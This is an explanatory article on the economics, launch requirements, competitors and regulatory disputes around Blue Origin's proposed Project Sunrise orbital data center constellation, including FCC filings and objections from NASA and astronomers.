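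Van Berkel starts from more favorable numbers. He uses Musk's figure of 100 kW per ton, or 10 kg per kW, and assumes that SpaceX's Starship rocket will lower the launch price to $200 per kilogram. A gigawatt would then cost $2 billion to launch, little compared with the cost of a data center on the ground. He doesn't calculate a break-even price. Google also used $200 per kilogram in a 2025 study of its own design, and thought launch prices could reach that level by the mid-2030s. It found that, at that price, launching the satellites could cost about as much per year as the electricity for a similar data center on the ground.

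The next table applies Turyshev's condition to three masses. The last column uses $68 million to $110 million for a New Glenn flight carrying a full 45 tons, or about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram.

| Mass per kW | Break-even cost per kg, launch and building | Launching 1 GW at $200 per kg | Launching 1 GW on New Glenn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | $1,000–4,000 | $2 billion | $15–24 billion |
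| 20 kg | $500–2,000 | $4 billion | $30–49 billion |
| 40 kg (Turyshev) | $250–1,000 | $8 billion | $60–98 billion |

If the satellites weigh 10 kg per kW, the cost of launching them at today's New Glenn price falls in the upper part of the break-even range and leaves some money for building them. At 40 kg per kW, the launch alone costs more than the top of that range. Blue Origin should pay less per launch than its customers do, but New Glenn would carry less than 45 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit, which would raise the cost per kilogram.

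Musk's mass figure looks optimistic. Nvidia's 120 kW rack for data centers on the ground weighs about 1.4 tons, or 11 kg per kW, without solar panels. A version for space could use much less metal. Even so, Turyshev estimates 29 kg per kW for the panels, batteries and radiators alone, and 34 to 59 kg per kW for the whole satellite. Lighter panels, hotter radiators and orbits that need no batteries would reduce the mass. The economics of orbital computing depend on these improvements as much as on cheaper rockets.

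The number of launches is also a problem. If each Sunrise satellite had 100 kW, the full system would supply about 5.2 GW. At 1 ton per satellite, Blue Origin would need 1,147 launches of the current New Glenn. At 4 tons, which corresponds to Turyshev's 40 kg per kW, it would need 4,691. If satellites lasted five years, the rocket could sustain only about 11,250 light satellites or 2,750 heavy ones, even if it flew 50 times a year and carried nothing else. The 9×4 would raise those numbers to 17,500 and 4,250. The plan therefore depends on the waiver of the FCC's deadlines, which would normally require 25,800 satellites within six years.

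The case for orbit is better when power on the ground is hard to get at any price. Turyshev cites projections that the average load of American data centers will grow by 17 to 46 GW between 2023 and 2028, and he notes that delays in getting power often come from grid connections and equipment rather than a lack of energy. A company facing a wait of years for power might pay extra for computing in orbit, but it would still have to wait for rockets. Meeting the projected growth with 100 kW satellites would take 170,000 to 461,000 of them, or three to nine times as many as Sunrise would have.

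Turyshev thinks two smaller markets are more credible at first. Computers in orbit could process images and other data that satellites collect, so the satellites would have less to send down. Operators could also put computers on communications satellites, which already have power, laser links and staff to run them. Blue Origin could do this on TeraWave satellites without Sunrise, but it hasn't announced a plan to.

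### SpaceX, Starcloud and Google

| System | Planned satellites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | FCC approval on November 25, 2026 |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 | Application pending; one test satellite launched |
| Blue Origin Project Sunrise | Up to 51,600 | Application pending |
| Google Project Suncatcher | Clusters of 81 in its published design | New Glenn launch ordered for 2029 |

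SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, seven weeks before Blue Origin. Its satellites would be 70 to 75 meters in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX's first deadline is in 2033 and its last is in 2040. In between, it has to launch a tenth of the system by November 2035 and half by November 2038, as Smith reported. A tenth would be 100,000 satellites, almost twice as many as Sunrise would have in total.

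SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) includes a sample layout of the company's system, with about half the satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and half in orbits tilted by about 30 degrees. The satellites in the 30-degree orbits would cross the Earth's shadow on every orbit, so they would need batteries or have to stop working for roughly a third of the time. Sunrise's smaller design has an advantage here, because all of its satellites would avoid most of this problem.

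SpaceX would send its computing satellites' data through Starlink, just as Blue Origin would use TeraWave. This similarity makes it more plausible that a company would want both kinds of network. But Starlink served households for years before SpaceX proposed orbital data centers, so a communications network can be worth building on its own. SpaceX also has an advantage because Starlink already works, while Blue Origin would have to build TeraWave and Sunrise together or rent capacity from someone else.

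Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, launched a test satellite with an Nvidia H100 AI chip in November 2025. It asked the FCC to approve up to 88,000 satellites before Blue Origin filed for Sunrise. An H100 uses at most 700 watts, so the test is little guide to powering and cooling a 100 kW satellite.

Google's published design has 81 satellites flying within about 1 km of a central point, close enough for the very fast links that training needs. Google has ordered a New Glenn launch from Blue Origin, even though Blue Origin plans a competing system, Sunrise. Blue Origin could therefore profit from orbital computing even if Sunrise never flies. Amazon's position is less clear. GeekWire pointed out that Sunrise might work with Amazon Web Services or compete with it.

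### The dispute with SpaceX

Before applying for Sunrise, Blue Origin commented on SpaceX's plan. RCR Wireless' *A face-off in space* reported that Blue Origin asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. According to SpaceX's reply of March 16, Blue Origin accepted that several operators can share low orbits and only wanted the license to state that it gave SpaceX no rights to particular ones. SpaceX's account is probably correct on this point, because it had no reason to make a rival's objection sound weaker. Amazon, however, did file a petition to deny the application.

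Blue Origin still strongly doubted the plan and called the million satellites "profoundly disproportionate", according to SatNews. SpaceX answered that its system would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. That figure is only partly reassuring, because satellites travel through a lot of space at more than 7 km per second and their paths cross.

SpaceX also accused Blue Origin of inconsistency for staying silent for years while Amazon asked the FCC to keep other satellites away from Amazon's orbits. SpaceX called the condition Blue Origin wanted a truism and objected that it would appear only on SpaceX's license.

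Three days later, Blue Origin filed for Sunrise. The application's file number contains the date March 10, which suggests that the company had started the paperwork within four days of commenting on SpaceX's plan. SpaceX responded by submitting Amazon's petition against SpaceX's own system and asking the FCC to apply the same arguments to Sunrise.

Amazon had complained that SpaceX provided "only the barest outline" of its system, according to Payload's *spacex v amazon heats up at the fcc*. The criticism applies equally to Sunrise, since SpaceX and Blue Origin both left a wide range of altitudes open and neither had finished designing its satellite.

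The charge of inconsistency is stronger against Amazon and Blue Origin together than against Blue Origin alone. Johnston described both companies as effectively under Bezos's control, but Amazon is a public company that makes its own filings. Blue Origin's request didn't conflict with its later application, because a license without rights to particular orbits would leave room for Sunrise. The FCC has since approved SpaceX's system despite Amazon's objections, which makes it harder for the agency to reject Sunrise for the same lack of detail.

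### NASA and the astronomers

NASA filed an objection to Sunrise in early May 2026. It said the satellites would overlap with orbits used for human spaceflight and science, and criticized the "notable absence of an orbital debris mitigation plan", according to SatNews. NASA was also concerned that the densely filled orbital planes would restrict when rockets can launch. In a plane of 1,000 satellites at 500 km, a satellite would pass any point on the orbit every six seconds.

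NASA told the FCC that it had made similar comments on other large constellations, as Forrester (2026) reported in *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites*. It also asked to work with Blue Origin on solutions. The company has promised to remove its satellites from orbit within five years of the end of their working lives.

The American Astronomical Society went further on May 19 and asked the FCC to deny the application, or at least to wait for an independent study of the harm to astronomy. It was concerned about radio emissions, re-entries and the satellites' radiators. A radiator at 300 kelvin glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, which is infrared light that ground-based telescopes can observe. Coating a satellite to look darker in visible light would not remove that glow.

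The society also expects the satellites to be visible all night from many observatories, which is right for high latitudes but overstated for many of the world's large observatories. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculates that at middle latitudes, satellites orbiting 500 km above the day-night line would disappear below the horizon about 90 minutes after sunset. By the same geometry, those at 1,800 km would remain visible for about two and a half hours after sunset. Satellites at both heights would reappear before sunrise.

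Marcy's prediction of objects almost as wide as the Moon and far brighter than any star doesn't apply to Sunrise as Blue Origin describes it. He assumes single 5 GW structures with panels 4 km on a side, while Sunrise might produce the same total power from 51,600 satellites. Marcy's method of scaling up from Starlink would give satellites with 250 to 564 square meters of panels a magnitude of roughly 4 to 6.5 at Starlink's height. Many would be visible to the naked eye from a dark place and brighter than the magnitude 7 limit that astronomers recommend.

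Re-entry would also be a bigger problem than it would be for TeraWave. If the satellites weighed 1 to 4 tons and lasted five years, about 10,000 to 41,000 tons would burn up each year as the full system was replaced. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists that found 10,000 tons a year could change upper-atmosphere temperatures by about 1.5 degrees.

A coalition of environmental and scientific groups has petitioned the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it reviews their combined effects, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*. The petition is unlikely to succeed. Smith reported that when the FCC approved SpaceX's system, it ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. NASA's objection could matter more for Sunrise because the FCC does regulate debris.

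### Where Sunrise stands

The FCC accepted the application for filing on April 17, 2026. When SpaceX received its approval on November 25, it was the only company with permission for an orbital data center system. As of early December, Sunrise still appears to be waiting for approval.

The FCC took just under ten months to decide on SpaceX's application. If it took as long with Sunrise, it would decide around the middle of January 2027. If it also set the same deadlines as for SpaceX, Blue Origin would then have until early 2034 to launch its first computing satellite and until early 2036 to have 5,160 in orbit, almost as many as in all of TeraWave.
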